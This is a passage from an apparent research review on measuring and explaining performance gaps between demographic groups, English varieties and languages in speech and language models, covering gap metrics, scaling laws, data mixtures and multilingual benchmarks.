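| Absolute gap (B − A) | 10 points | 6 points |
| Relative gap (B ÷ A) | 2.0 | 2.5 |
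| Worst-group error rate | 20% | 10% |

The absolute gap shrank because group B's error rate fell by 10 percentage points and group A's by only 6. The relative gap grew because group A's errors fell by 60 per cent and group B's by only 50 per cent. Someone could honestly report either that the gap had narrowed or that it had widened. Held and colleagues face the same choice with their relative scaling laws, which track gaps as models grow.

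The absolute gap better measures the extra trouble a person has. If these are word error rates, a member of group B used to correct 10 more words per hundred than a member of group A and now corrects 6 more. The ratio shows how unevenly the remaining errors fall, but it depends on whether one counts errors or successes. The ratio of the two groups' accuracies went from 1.13 (90 ÷ 80) to 1.07 (96 ÷ 90), so by that measure the gap narrowed. Counting errors is usually better. Barocas and colleagues cite a warning from the US standards institute NIST that readers hardly notice differences between accuracies in the high nineties. Yet if the accuracy of a face scanner that admits staff to an office falls from 99 to 98 per cent, twice as many employees are stuck outside.

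When there are more than two groups, researchers often report the max-min ratio, which is the worst-served group's error rate divided by the best-served group's. This ratio depends only on those two groups. In Ginjala and colleagues' tests, Whisper-large-v3 had error rates of 10.3 per cent for Black speakers and 9.4 per cent for white speakers, a ratio of 1.09, but its max-min ratio across all seven ethnic groups was 3.13. This implies that the best-served group had an error rate of about 3.3 per cent. The max-min ratio is undefined when the best-served group has no errors, as happened when *Gender Shades* tested Microsoft's program on lighter-skinned men.

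A more serious problem is that ratios can make worse models look fairer. Qwen3-1.7B had the lowest error rate for Black speakers but the largest relative gap between Black and white speakers, because its error rate for white speakers was only 2.8 per cent. An older model had the smallest max-min ratio, 1.58, even though it got 41.6 per cent of Black speakers' words wrong. When the researchers silenced 30 per cent of each recording, the ratio between ethnic groups fell for all nine models, because the transcripts became poor for everyone.

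Worst-group performance is the score of whichever group does worst. Making other groups' results worse can narrow a gap, but it cannot improve this score. The score doesn't show how far ahead the other groups are, though, so it needs to be reported alongside a gap.

### An average that concealed a growing gap

Kolluri, Kampouridis and Shekhar (2026), in *Pruning for Efficiency, Paying in Fairness*, reported all three measures for a speech recogniser as they pruned it, removing parts of the trained model so that it needed less computation to run. Pruning differs from adding training data, but it raises the same question of whether the average reflects what happens to each group. They started with Whisper's 32 sound-processing layers, removed two at a time, retrained the component that connects them to a language model, and tested each version on 26,417 Fair-Speech recordings.

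| Layers removed | Error rate, everyone | Black speakers | Asian speakers | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 21.6% | 27.2% | 13.7% | 13.5 points | 1.99 |
| 2 | 21.1% | 28.1% | 13.1% | 15.0 points | 2.15 |
| 4 | 25.2% | 34.3% | 16.3% | 18.0 points | 2.10 |
| 8 | 37.6% | 51.0% | 26.5% | 24.5 points | 1.92 |

With two layers removed, the average improved by half a point, but results for Black speakers got 0.9 points worse. A developer who looked only at the average would have chosen the pruned model and missed both the decline for Black speakers and the wider gap between groups.

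The evidence for this decline is moderate. Kolluri and colleagues give a p-value of 0.009, but they tested seven ethnic groups, and a standard correction for seven comparisons raises it to about 0.06. They also trained each version only once, so some of the difference could be chance variation between training runs. The later rows give stronger evidence. With eight layers removed, the absolute gap had nearly doubled, although the ratio was slightly lower than at the start.

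The two measures also diverged on Common Voice, a collection of recordings by volunteers. Pruning eight layers raised the error rate from 11.1 to 17.8 per cent for speakers with American accents and from 15.8 to 24.8 per cent for those with Indian and other South Asian accents. The absolute gap grew from 4.7 to 7.0 points, while the ratio changed little, from 1.42 to 1.39. Kolluri and colleagues conclude from the stable ratio that pruning did not disproportionately widen the accent gap. That is fair as a statement about proportions, but pruning still increased the number of additional words that speakers with South Asian accents would have to correct compared with American speakers.

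The researchers gave the unpruned recogniser extra training with LoRA, a method that updates only a small number of added parameters. The average error rate fell from 21.6 to 17.7 per cent, and recognition improved for every ethnic group, but the ratio between the error rates for Black and Asian speakers rose from 1.99 to 2.20.

### How many test items does a group need?

Suppose a benchmark has 10,000 items drawn at random, and a group makes up 1 per cent of the population. The group then has about 100 items. The standard error of a score p on n items, which measures how much the score would vary from one random sample to another, is

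√(p(1 − p) / n).

For a score of 50 per cent on 100 items, the standard error is √(0.5 × 0.5 / 100) = 0.05, or 5 percentage points. The usual 95 per cent margin is about twice the standard error, so the group's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. The margin for the whole benchmark is 1 point. A developer could therefore be confident that the average had risen by two points without being able to tell whether the group's score had fallen by five.

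The margin of error shrinks only with the square root of the number of items. Reducing it to 2 points would take 2,500 items from the group. Getting that many would require a random benchmark of 250,000 items or, far more cheaply, deliberately collecting more items from that group. Testing the old and new models on the same items also helps, because neither model then gets an easier set of questions.

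These formulas assume that the items are independent, which is often untrue. Koenecke and colleagues report a standard error of only 0.4 percentage points for black speakers, apparently calculated as if the 2,141 snippets were independent, although they came from 73 people. A gap of 16 points would still be distinguishable from zero with a much larger margin of error, but a gap of 2 points might not be.

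Chance also distorts comparisons among many groups. If a model is exactly 80 per cent accurate for each of 20 groups, and each group is tested on 100 items, the lowest group will typically score about 73 per cent and the highest about 87 by luck alone, an apparent gap of around 15 points. A worst-group score without a margin of error can therefore make a model look less accurate for one group when it is equally accurate for all of them.

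### Missing and contested labels

Most text and speech has no record of who produced it. Common Voice invites volunteers to state their accent, but Kolluri and colleagues' accent comparison included only 3,008 of the 16,391 English test recordings. The results may not hold for people who don't state their accent if they differ from those who do.

Evaluators can guess missing group labels from names, photographs or writing style, but wrong guesses distort the measured gap. If the true scores are 80 for group A and 70 for group B, and a fifth of the items labeled B come from A, then B appears to score 72 and the gap shrinks from 10 points to 8. Barocas and colleagues also object on ethical grounds to assigning people to groups they may not identify with, and point out that some people would prefer not to appear in such a dataset. Asking people directly is better, though slower and more expensive.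 Even *Gender Shades* used names, titles and appearance to label its subjects as men or women, and had no category for anyone else.

Labelled data is even scarcer for intersectional groups, such as black women, because every added attribute divides the sample again. Error rates can differ greatly between these groups. In Koenecke and colleagues' interviews, they were 41 per cent for black men, 30 for black women, 21 for white men and 17 for white women. Kolluri and colleagues did not examine intersections, and they require 200 recordings before they analyse a group. Fair-Speech has 749 recordings by Middle Eastern and North African speakers. Splitting them by two genders and three income levels would leave about 125 in each group on average, which is below that minimum.

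### Gaps that even the best possible model would show

A gap between groups does not necessarily mean that the model is treating one of them badly, even when the gap is real and measured on plenty of well-labelled data. *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness* (Pfohl, Harris and colleagues, 2025) shows this for models that predict a yes-or-no outcome, such as whether a patient has a disease.

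Suppose the best possible model is right 95 per cent of the time for patients with clear signs and 60 per cent of the time for the rest, whose signs are ambiguous. In group A, 80 per cent of patients have clear signs, and in group B only 40 per cent do. The model's accuracy is 0.8 × 95 + 0.2 × 60 = 88 per cent for A and 0.4 × 95 + 0.6 × 60 = 74 per cent for B. The gap is 14 percentage points, although no model could do better for either group with the same information. Making the scores equal would require making the model worse for group A.

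Pfohl and colleagues recommend reporting a weighted comparison alongside the unweighted one. In this example, an evaluator would reweight the patients so that both groups had the same mix of clear and ambiguous signs, and the gap would disappear. Koenecke and colleagues similarly matched speakers by age and gender. The method needs an explicit assumption about why the groups differ, and it can fail when people are selectively missing from the data. If a hospital records only the patients it decided to treat, reweighting those records may not show how the model performs on the people the hospital turned away.

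Evaluators also have to decide which differences to adjust for. Barocas and colleagues describe a face recogniser that does badly on hairstyles more common among one gender. If those hairstyles are more common among women, adjusting for hairstyle could remove the measured gap between men and women, but the system would still fail more often on women.

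## When does other people's data help or hurt a group?

Other people's data helps a group when the two have something in common to learn. A speech recogniser can learn to ignore traffic noise from anyone's recordings, but it can learn how a dialect pronounces its vowels only from people who speak it or something close to it. Rolf, Worledge and colleagues (2021), in *Representation Matters*, proposed a scaling law that keeps these two kinds of learning apart. For a group g, it is roughly

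E_g = s × n_g^(−p) + t × n^(−q) + d

where E_g is the model's error on the group, n_g is the number of training examples from the group, and n is the number from everyone.

The term s × n_g^(−p) is the error that only the group's own examples can reduce. The term t × n^(−q) is the error that anyone's examples can reduce, and d is the error that remains however much data the developer collects. The exponents p and q set how quickly the first two terms shrink as data grows. If a developer trains a separate model for each group, other people's data has no effect, so t is zero. If group membership makes no difference to the task, s is zero and only the total number of examples matters.

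Bender and colleagues left open whether the amount of a community's text matters more than its share of the collection. Under this law, only the amount matters, so a community whose text grows fivefold gets better results even if its share halves.

### A worked example

Suppose s = 10, t = 5, p = q = 0.5 and d = 0.02 for both groups, and 90 per cent of 10,000 examples come from the larger group. The smaller group has 1,000 examples, and its error is 10/√1,000 + 5/√10,000 + 0.02 = 0.316 + 0.05 + 0.02 = 0.386, or 38.6 per cent. The table shows what happens when the developer collects a million examples instead.

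| Training data | Larger group's error | Smaller group's error | Absolute gap | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 examples, split 90/10 | 17.5% | 38.6% | 21.1 points | 2.2 |
| 1,000,000 examples, split 90/10 | 3.6% | 5.7% | 2.1 points | 1.6 |
| 1,000,000 examples, all new ones from the larger group | 3.5% | 34.1% | 30.6 points | 9.7 |

If the split stays the same, the gap narrows by both measures. If every new example comes from the larger group, as in a web crawl that keeps finding the same kinds of writer, the absolute gap grows by nearly half and the ratio more than quadruples. The smaller group's error still falls by 4.5 points, because other people's data reduces the shared part of the error.

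The relative gap can also widen when the split stays the same. Suppose the smaller group's error has a floor of 8 per cent, perhaps because its recordings are noisier. Its error then falls from 44.6 to 11.7 per cent as the data grows from 10,000 to a million examples. The absolute gap shrinks from 27.1 to 8.1 percentage points, but the ratio of the two groups' errors rises from 2.5 to 3.3, because the larger group's error has further to fall before it reaches its floor.

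So under this law, the gap between groups can widen, but adding data can't make any group's results worse in absolute terms. None of the law's constants is negative, so adding an example from anyone either lowers a group's error or leaves it unchanged. The error can rise only if the group loses examples. The formula assumes that added data never hurts, which is sometimes false for real data.

### How well the law fits

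Rolf and colleagues tested the law on five datasets: photographs of animals and vehicles, images of skin lesions, book reviews, records from online courses and US census data. They divided each dataset into two groups, such as patients over and under 55, and trained models on different proportions of the two while keeping the total number of examples constant. The average error for the whole population hardly changed over a wide range of proportions, but the errors for the individual groups changed considerably.

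The relative effects of a group's own data and everyone's data varied by dataset. In the photographs, pictures of vehicles had almost no effect on accuracy for animals. With skin lesions, images of older patients helped the model with younger ones, but not the other way round. For the book reviews, course records and census data, the total number of examples had a larger effect than the number from the group itself.

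The fitted curves followed the general trends, but the constants were uncertain. In one experiment, the researchers drew ten small pilot samples of book reviews, fitted the law to each, and used each fit to choose the mix of two genres for a new training set of 40,000 reviews. The recommended share for one genre ranged from almost zero to 82 per cent. The law is therefore better for thinking about how data affects performance than for making precise forecasts.

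One of its predictions is that a training set should often over-represent minorities, even if the developer cares only about average error across the population. When groups differ only in size, the best share for each is proportional to its population share raised to the power 1/(p + 1). In the worked example, that gives the smaller group about 19 per cent of the training data instead of 10 per cent. Each extra example from a group helps less than the one before, so at a 90/10 split, adding one from the smaller group lowers the population's average error about 2.4 times as much as adding one from the larger group.

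With 10,000 examples, raising the smaller group's share to 19 per cent would cut its error from 38.6 to 30.1 per cent and raise the larger group's from 17.5 to 18.1 per cent. The average error would fall slightly, from 19.6 to 19.3 per cent. This depends on the groups being equally hard to learn, but the fitted constants often did not meet that condition.

### When a group's own examples matter

Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025), in *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, looked for a way to tell in advance whether a group needs its own data. They fine-tuned partly trained models, which means they trained them further on a smaller dataset. For each pair of groups, they made 11 versions of that dataset, all the same size, with one group's share rising from 0 to 100 per cent.

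The results varied widely. A model that detects fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays was equally accurate for older patients whether or not the fine-tuning data included any of them. A model for skin lesions was almost 10 per cent less accurate on images from one source if it had trained on none of them. The usual explanations did not predict which groups would benefit from a larger share of the data. Some groups that were rare in the original training data, or on which the original model performed poorly, gained almost nothing.

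A better predictor was how differently the model represents the two groups internally. A network turns each input into a list of numbers before it gives an answer, and Alloula and colleagues measured how far these numbers differed between groups when the correct answer was the same. They illustrate this with a model that classifies handwritten digits as odd or even. Colour is irrelevant to the task, and the model represented red and green digits similarly, so it could learn from red digits and do well on green ones. But when a model was trained only on digits below five, its accuracy on the higher digits fell sharply.

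The researchers also proved a limited version of the claim. If the representations differ by at most ε on a scale from 0 to 1, changing the groups' shares can change a group's accuracy by at most 2ε, plus any change in overall accuracy. This limit is loose, since the measured difference between low and high digits was 0.17, which would allow a change of 34 percentage points. The correlations are stronger practical evidence, because they held across datasets and when the researchers trained models from scratch.

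They then applied the method to two large medical models. As they had predicted from their measurements, balancing the data by gender or ethnicity made little difference, while balancing it by type of X-ray procedure or camera position raised average group accuracy by 2 to 3 percentage points. Ethnic representation may still matter in other settings, since the study used categories as coarse as white and non-white and only tasks with two possible answers. The researchers warn that others could misuse the result to justify not collecting data from marginalised groups.

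### Data that brings misleading correlations

Rolf and colleagues also found a case their law cannot describe. Of the 16,965 skin images in their full training set, 7,401 came from a single study, SONIC, in which every lesion was benign. Leaving SONIC out made the model better on images from the other studies. The chance that it rated a random malignant lesion as more suspicious than a random benign one rose from 89.0 to 90.5 per cent.

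Compton, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *When More is Less*, studied this kind of harm systematically with four collections of chest X-rays. They trained one version of a model on one hospital's images and another with a second hospital's images added, then tested each version on patients from both hospitals. They divided the test patients into four groups, by hospital and by whether they had the disease, and recorded the accuracy for the group where it was lowest. In 43 per cent of 108 comparisons, adding the second hospital's images reduced this lowest accuracy, even though the test included patients from that hospital.

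Their explanation is that the model learns to use the hospital as a clue to whether a patient has pneumonia. In one hospital's collection 6.8 per cent of images showed pneumonia, and in another's only 1.3 per cent. A model trained on both can improve its average performance by diagnosing pneumonia less readily in images that look as if they came from the second hospital. Patients there who do have pneumonia are then more likely to go undiagnosed.

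The evidence for this explanation is good. If the model uses the hospital as a clue, accuracy should rise for patients whose diagnosis fits the hospital's pattern and fall for the others. That happened in 37 of the 47 comparisons in which the worst-group score fell. The clue is also easy to find, since a network could tell one pair of collections from the other with 99.6 per cent accuracy from a patch of 8 by 8 pixels. Equalising disease rates between the hospitals usually helped, but in some cases training on one hospital's data alone was still better.

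These groups are combinations of hospital and diagnosis, not communities, and many of the models performed poorly to begin with. For pneumonia, the median worst-group accuracy was 16 per cent. The same thing could still happen to a dialect. If most of the African American English in a moderation dataset came from posts that annotators had labelled abusive, a model could learn to treat the dialect itself as a sign of abuse, and adding that data would make the model less accurate for ordinary speakers.

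### Languages that compete for capacity

The curse of multilinguality, which Diaz and Madaio used as a comparison, has a different cause. Languages share a model's limited capacity, so adding more leaves less for each. Conneau, Khandelwal and colleagues named the curse in *Unsupervised Cross-lingual Representation Learning at Scale* (2019). They trained models of the same size on 7 to 100 languages and tested whether they could tell if one sentence follows from another. Going from 7 to 15 languages helped, especially for languages with little text. After that, performance fell across all languages. Average accuracy was 71.8 per cent with 7 languages and 67.7 per cent with 100.

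Chang, Arnett and colleagues (2023), in *When Is Multilinguality a Curse?*, trained over 10,000 small models to measure how adding text in other languages affects performance in each of 252 languages. They expressed each gain or loss as the amount of text in the language itself that would have to be added or removed to produce the same change.

| Text in the language itself | Effect of adding other languages | Smallest models | Largest models |
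|---|---|---|---|
| 1 million tokens | Like gaining extra text | up to 12% more | up to 33% more |
| 1 billion tokens | Like losing text | 88% less | 63% less |

Adding text from other languages improved performance in languages with little text, especially when the added languages had similar grammar, but worsened it in languages with plenty. This is the reverse of the usual worry that adding languages does the most harm to those with little data. However, for languages with 10 million tokens, adding a billion tokens from other languages hurt performance in all but the largest models.

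Those largest models had only 45 million parameters, and later research with bigger ones found a milder effect. In *ATLAS*, Longpre, Kudugunta and colleagues (2025) ran 774 training experiments with models of up to 8 billion parameters. They estimate that covering four times as many languages without making any of them worse requires a model 1.4 times as large and 2.74 times as much data in total. That is 32 per cent less data for each language, because training on one language can improve results in another. English was among the most useful languages to train alongside for 19 of 30 languages, but Urdu and Pashto combined badly with every other language considered.

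The older results are also hard to interpret because adding one language often means training less on another. Foroutan, Teiletche and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Multilingual Data Mixtures in Language Model Pretraining*, separated the two effects by varying the amount of English used to train models of 1.1 and 3 billion parameters. When they kept the total at 100 billion tokens, results in other languages began to get worse once English took up more than about 40 per cent. But when they added English to a fixed 90 billion tokens of the other languages, results in those languages did not get worse, even with English at 60 per cent of the total. Most of the harm therefore came from the loss of a language's own data, as Rolf and colleagues' law would predict.

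Foroutan and colleagues also increased the number of languages from 25 to 400 while keeping the amount of English constant. When they kept the other languages in their natural proportions, the English loss was 2.678 with both 25 and 400 languages. When they gave rare languages extra weight, the English loss rose slightly, from 2.675 to 2.707. They attribute this rise partly to the poorer quality of the text available in those languages.

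The curse may have no fundamental cause. *There is No Theoretical Curse of Multilinguality For Embedding Space Structure* (2026) proves that the capacity of a model's internal representations needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of languages, so going from 100 to 1,000 languages takes no more additional capacity than going from 10 to 100. The proof shows that a good arrangement of the languages exists, but it doesn't show that training will find it. The same researchers did observe the curse in practice, and its severity depended on the data, computing power and evaluation method.

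### Labels that conflict

More capacity does not help if two groups need different answers to the same question. *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues, 2018) gives a simple example in which a model must choose one number for everyone. The right answer is −1 for one group and +1 for the other, and the error is the square of the distance from the right answer. With equal numbers of examples from each group, choosing 0 minimises the average error and gives both groups an error of 1.

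Suppose the developer now adds data from the first group until it makes up 90 per cent of the total. The best choice moves to −0.8. The first group's error falls to 0.04 and the second group's rises to 3.24, although the second group has lost none of its data. The average error falls from 1 to 0.36, so the developer sees a large improvement. If the error is the plain distance instead of its square, the choice jumps to −1 as soon as the first group has a majority.

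Other people's data alone caused this absolute decline. Something similar can happen to a grammar checker if annotators disagree about whether "she be working" is correct. Adding more annotators who speak only standard English would push the checker towards rejecting the sentence, because each group's share of the data matters as well as the amount.

### Users who leave

The other mechanism that Hashimoto and colleagues describe needs no disagreement about the right answer. People who get poor results from a product may stop using it, and a developer who trains the next version on current users' data then has fewer examples from them. In the researchers' model, the expected number of users a group has in the next round is

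next users = current users × share who stay + newcomers.

If the share of users who stay each round is constant, the group's size settles at the number of newcomers per round divided by the share who leave. With 1,000 newcomers per round, the group settles at 10,000 users if 90 per cent stay and 5,000 if 80 per cent stay.

Small differences between groups can grow in this way. In one simulation, two groups began with equal numbers and similarly high accuracy, and the share of each group that stayed equalled the model's accuracy for that group. By chance, one group had slightly fewer examples, so the next model fitted it slightly less well and more of its members left. In most runs, the model's accuracy for that group was falling rapidly after about 300 rounds.

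To test the idea with people, the researchers had online workers copy tweets in African American English or standard English using an autocomplete system. They asked the workers how satisfied they were with the system and whether they would keep using it, then fed the answers into the simulation. With ordinary training, median satisfaction for the African American English tweets was 3.7 out of 5, and 70 per cent of users stayed. With a training method that gives extra weight to examples with high loss, these figures rose to 4.0 and 85 per cent, while results for standard English fell only slightly.

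This evidence is suggestive but indirect, because nobody left a product and the workers who copied the tweets did not necessarily speak the dialect. The workers' comments also pointed to a small mismatch between the training loss and what they valued, since they seemed to value help with slang more than help with common words.

If users left, the assumption that protects groups in Rolf and colleagues' law could fail, because a group's own examples could shrink while the total grew. In the worked example, if the smaller group went from 1,000 examples to 500 while the total rose to a million, its error would increase from 38.6 to 47.2 per cent. A developer could prevent this by keeping departed users' data, at least while it remained up to date.

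### What a larger model can fix

A larger model helps most directly with competition for capacity. In Conneau and colleagues' experiments, widening a model trained on 30 languages brought its accuracy back to that of a model trained on 7, but widening was not enough for a model trained on 100. Longpre and colleagues found that increasing model size reduced the penalty for extra languages more than increasing the amount of data did.

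Compton and colleagues suggest that larger networks might make better use of the added data, but they did not test any. There is less reason to expect larger networks to ignore misleading correlations, since recognising a hospital from a few pixels takes very little capacity.

When groups give exactly the same input conflicting labels, a model can't match both, however large it is. A larger model can help if something in the input shows whose standard applies, such as the rest of a message written in African American English, because it has more room to learn both sets of rules.

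When dissatisfied users leave, the effect of a larger model depends on who gains most from it. Suppose again that each group has 1,000 newcomers per round and that the share who stay equals the model's accuracy. If a larger model raises accuracy from 90 to 98 per cent for one group and from 80 to 90 per cent for the other, the better-served group grows from 10,000 users to 50,000 and the worse-served group from 5,000 to 10,000. The worse-served group doubles in size, but its share of all users falls from a third to a sixth. The extra examples should help it wherever the two groups want the same answers, but its smaller share will hurt it wherever they want different ones.

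## Do gaps between dialects and languages close as models grow?

A larger model can learn more from every group's data, but smaller groups may not catch up, because the best-served group may gain even more. Researchers test this by measuring performance for the same groups at several scales and comparing how fast it improves for each. In the most careful experiment on English, performance improved with scale for every regional variety, but some fell further behind US English. Results for other languages and for speech are more mixed, partly because few studies change only one factor at a time.

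### An early test on tweets

In *Scaling Language Models*, Rae, Borgeaud and colleagues (2021) measured the perplexity of Gopher models of several sizes on two collections of tweets, one associated with African American writers and one with white writers. Perplexity was higher on the African American tweets at every size. It fell on both collections as the models grew, but at about the same rate, so the gap did not close.

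The tweets are a rough test. *Holistic Evaluation of Language Models* (Liang, Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) used the same collection, which has about 830,000 tweets in the African American group and 7.3 million in the white group. The labels rest on a statistical estimate of each poster's ethnicity, so some are probably wrong. One of the African American examples spells "phone" as "fone" and "because" as "kuz", and such spellings are harder for any model to predict. The size of the gap is therefore hard to interpret, but the trend is easier because every model was tested on the same spellings.

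### A scaling law for gaps

Held and colleagues built a method around such trends. They start with an ordinary power law for each group's error, without a floor:

E(F) = α × F^(−β)

Here F is the compute used in training, and α and β set the curve's height and steepness. Dividing the law for one variety of English by the law for US English gives a law for the gap between them:

G(F) = γ × F^(Δβ)

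G is the ratio of the two errors. The constant γ is the ratio of the two α values, so it describes the initial gap. Δβ is the β for US English minus the β for the other variety. If Δβ is positive, US English improves faster and the relative gap widens. If it is negative, the gap narrows, and if it is zero, the gap stays the same.

If β is 0.10 for US English and 0.08 for another variety, Δβ is 0.02. Each tenfold increase in compute then raises the ratio of the other variety's error to US English's by nearly 5 per cent (10^0.02 ≈ 1.047), even though both errors keep falling.

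Held and colleagues trained 255 language models, 85 on each of three text collections. CommonPile contains public-domain and openly licensed text, DCLM is a filtered web crawl, and Nemotron-CC mixes web pages with machine-written rephrasings of them. Compute budgets ranged from 10^18 to 10^20 FLOPs. At each budget, the researchers tried several splits of compute between model size and amount of text, and used the one with the lowest loss. Model size and training data therefore grew together, as they usually do in practice.

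### Regional varieties of English

The test texts came from the International Corpus of English, which has about a million words from each country, all produced by people with at least a secondary education. Held and colleagues used only the written texts because the spoken part of the US collection was unavailable. They measured loss in bits per byte.

Loss fell for every variety. The table shows how the gap with US English changed. Gaps are percentages of the loss on US English, and ranges cover the three training collections.

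| Variety | Change in the gap per tenfold increase in compute |
|---|---|
| Canada | Narrowed by 0.3 to 0.5 points |
| Singapore | Changed by 0.1 points at most |
| Nigeria | Widened by 0.3 to 0.8 points |
| Sri Lanka | Widened by 0.5 to 0.9 points |

These changes are small. At the fastest of these rates, a million times as much compute would widen Nigeria's gap by about 5 points, and nobody knows whether the trend would hold that far.

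Across ten national collections, however, the gap closed faster, or widened more slowly, for countries that had more English speakers online when the texts were collected. The correlation was between 0.82 and 0.84, depending on the training data (1 would be a perfect correlation). With each tenfold increase in compute, the change in the gap was 0.3 to 0.4 points more favourable, on average, for a country with ten times as many English speakers online. The researchers did not measure how much English from each country was in the training data, and online population is only a stand-in for it. But the pattern fits Bender and colleagues' concern that web crawls favour people who were already well represented.

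The initial gap showed no clear relation to online population, so a gap measured on small models is a poor guide to the gap on larger ones. With DCLM, Canada and Sri Lanka swapped ranks at about 3 × 10^19 FLOPs. With CommonPile, Nigeria and Singapore began within a point of each other, and at 10^20 FLOPs Singapore was about 2 per cent behind US English and Nigeria about 5 per cent. Held and colleagues report that Singapore overtook Nigeria only at 6 × 10^19 FLOPs. At the rates in the table, a 3-point lead could not develop between 6 × 10^19 and 10^20 FLOPs, so at least one of these figures must be wrong.

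The gaps may also have widened because some texts are harder to predict than others even for a perfect model, which the law for the gap doesn't account for because it has no floor. Suppose that Nigerian texts are inherently harder by 0.04 bits per byte and that models learn everything else equally well. If the loss on US English falls from 1.20 to 0.90, the loss on Nigerian English falls from 1.24 to 0.94. The absolute gap stays the same, but the relative gap grows from 3.3 to 4.4 per cent, about as much as Nigeria's actual gap widened over the whole experiment.

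This explanation alone would not account for the correlation with online population. It also fits poorly with what happened when Held and colleagues added data without enlarging the model.

### More data or a larger model?

To separate the two effects, the researchers first varied model size while keeping the amount of training text fixed. (They give that amount as 10 billion tokens in one place and about 500 million in another.) The gaps shifted much as they had in the main experiment. The researchers then used a single model design with 40 million parameters and varied only the amount of text. All the varieties improved, and the relative gaps hardly changed.

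This is the most direct evidence available on whether more training data widens gaps. On these texts, more data neither widened nor closed them. If a difference in floors had caused the widening seen elsewhere, the relative gaps should have grown here too, since the loss was also falling.

Rolf and colleagues' law makes the result less surprising. If every new batch of text has the same mix as the last, each variety's own text grows by the same proportion as the total. When the exponents for a group's own data and everyone's data are equal and the error floor is negligible, both groups' errors then shrink by the same proportion, so their ratio stays constant. The test therefore shows what happens when a developer collects more text in the same mix, not when most of the new text comes from people who were already well represented.

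The model was also tiny, even by the standards of 2020. It may have had too few parameters to learn what was distinctive about the rarer varieties, however much text it processed. The gaps might change if a developer added a trillion tokens to the training of a model thousands of times larger.

It is harder to explain why English from Nigeria and Sri Lanka fell behind as models grew. If varieties of English compete for a model's capacity, a larger model should have room for the rarer ones to catch up. Larger models may retain more names, places and other details, and the training text may contain far more of these details about countries with many people online. The gap would then reflect what Nigerians write about as well as how they write. Held and colleagues did not test this.

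Their result also differs from that of Rae and colleagues, who enlarged their models and saw the gap for African American English stay roughly the same. The two findings are compatible because the regional shifts were under one point per tenfold increase in compute, which could be easy to miss when comparing two curves by eye, and some varieties, such as Singapore's, showed almost no shift.

### School subjects converged

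Held and colleagues applied the same method to the academic questions in MMLU and found that gaps between subjects mostly closed as compute grew. With Nemotron-CC, the loss fell from 2.45 to 1.56 on science and mathematics questions and from 3.16 to 1.61 on humanities questions, so the humanities loss went from 29 per cent higher to 3 per cent higher. With CommonPile, every other group of subjects ended within 5 per cent of science and mathematics. The gaps closed more slowly with DCLM, where the humanities loss was still 12 per cent higher at the largest compute budget.

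Scores on different school subjects may converge because all the questions use standard English and the same multiple-choice format. Much of what a model learns from chemistry questions therefore also helps with law. In Rolf and colleagues' terms, data from any group can reduce a large part of the error. A developer who saw only the MMLU results might wrongly conclude that scale also closes the gap for Nigerian English.

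The MMLU results are also better evidence about usefulness, because Held and colleagues showed that loss on these questions predicts how many a model answers correctly, including for models they had not trained. They had no such task for regional English, and they acknowledge that the link between predicting text well and being useful to the people who write it is not well studied. A model that is 5 per cent worse at predicting Nigerian essays might be just as good at answering Nigerian users' questions, or noticeably worse.

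Even the largest compute budget that Held and colleagues studied, 10^20 FLOPs, was small; Chinchilla used nearly 6,000 times as much in 2022. The models also had not been trained further to follow instructions, and Yang found that dialects are at a disadvantage at every stage, from splitting text into tokens to producing answers. The gap users experience could therefore grow or shrink after the stage that Held and colleagues studied.

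### Exam questions in 91 languages

Gaps between languages are much larger than gaps between varieties of written English. For *INCLUDE-2.0*, Romanou, Grandury and colleagues (2026) collected more than 220,000 multiple-choice questions in 91 languages from 86 countries. Most came from local school exams, professional tests and licensing exams such as driving tests. Every question has an English translation, so the researchers could compare a model's accuracy on the same question in two languages.

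To test the effect of model size, Romanou and colleagues used only questions whose answers are the same everywhere, such as those in mathematics or physics. They fitted a statistical model that predicts whether an answer is correct from the number of parameters, the language of the question, and the interaction between the two. A positive interaction would mean that the gap between English and the local language is smaller for larger models. The estimate was positive but small, and its margin of error included zero. They conclude that larger models are more accurate, but that there is no reliable evidence that the gap narrows.

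Their averages look a little more hopeful when compared within model families. Five families of downloadable models appear in more than one size. The middle column below shows how many points more accurate each model was in English on questions with universal answers. The last column shows the gap between questions about widely documented facts about a region and questions about facts found mainly in local sources, both asked in the local language.

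| Family and sizes, in billions of parameters | Advantage of English | Advantage of widely documented facts |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 to 27 | 9.2 → 4.0 points | 14.4 → 21.6 points |
| Qwen 3, 8 to 32 | 9.6 → 7.3 | 22.8 → 19.6 |
| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 | 16.3 → 10.1 | 8.9 → 20.1 |
| Aya Expanse, 8 to 32 | 16.5 → 13.0 | 7.6 → 18.5 |
| Apertus, 8 to 70 | 9.2 → 9.2 | 11.1 → 12.9 |

The language gap narrowed in four model families and stayed the same in the fifth. These are differences between averages, without margins of error, so they do not overturn the statistical result. But the families were trained on different amounts of non-English text, and combining them may have hidden a real trend within each one.

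The gap in local knowledge widened in four of the five model families. Facts about a country's traditional instruments, folk practices or local historical figures appear mostly in its own languages, and accuracy on these facts rose less with model size than accuracy on famous events and people. Part of the widening is an artefact, because the smallest models scored close to the 25 per cent expected from guessing on both kinds of question, which left little room for a gap. The larger Llama model still answered 45.3 per cent of questions about locally documented facts correctly, compared with 65.4 per cent for widely documented ones.

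The four commercial models that Romanou and colleagues tested did better on the language gap but not on the gap in local knowledge. Three of the four were more accurate in the local language than in English, by up to 5.6 points, even on questions with universal answers. This is partly due to the English translations, which an AI model produced without full human checking, because a mistranslated question lowers only the English score. The commercial models scored an average of 14.5 points higher on widely documented facts than on local ones, almost the same as the 14.4-point gap among models with downloadable parameters. The commercial developers do not disclose parameter counts, so outsiders cannot tell how much of their models' strength in local languages comes from size. The same companies have since released stronger models.

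The tested models seem to lack some local knowledge altogether. As a group, they did no better than chance in either language on 13.6 per cent of the questions about regional facts. Among countries with many questions, this share was highest for Ghana and Nigeria.

Averages also hid that the best model varied by language. Gemini 3.5 Flash had the highest overall accuracy in local languages, but another model scored higher in 36 of the 91 languages, and the difference was statistically significant in 8 of those.

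### Agents, grammar and translation

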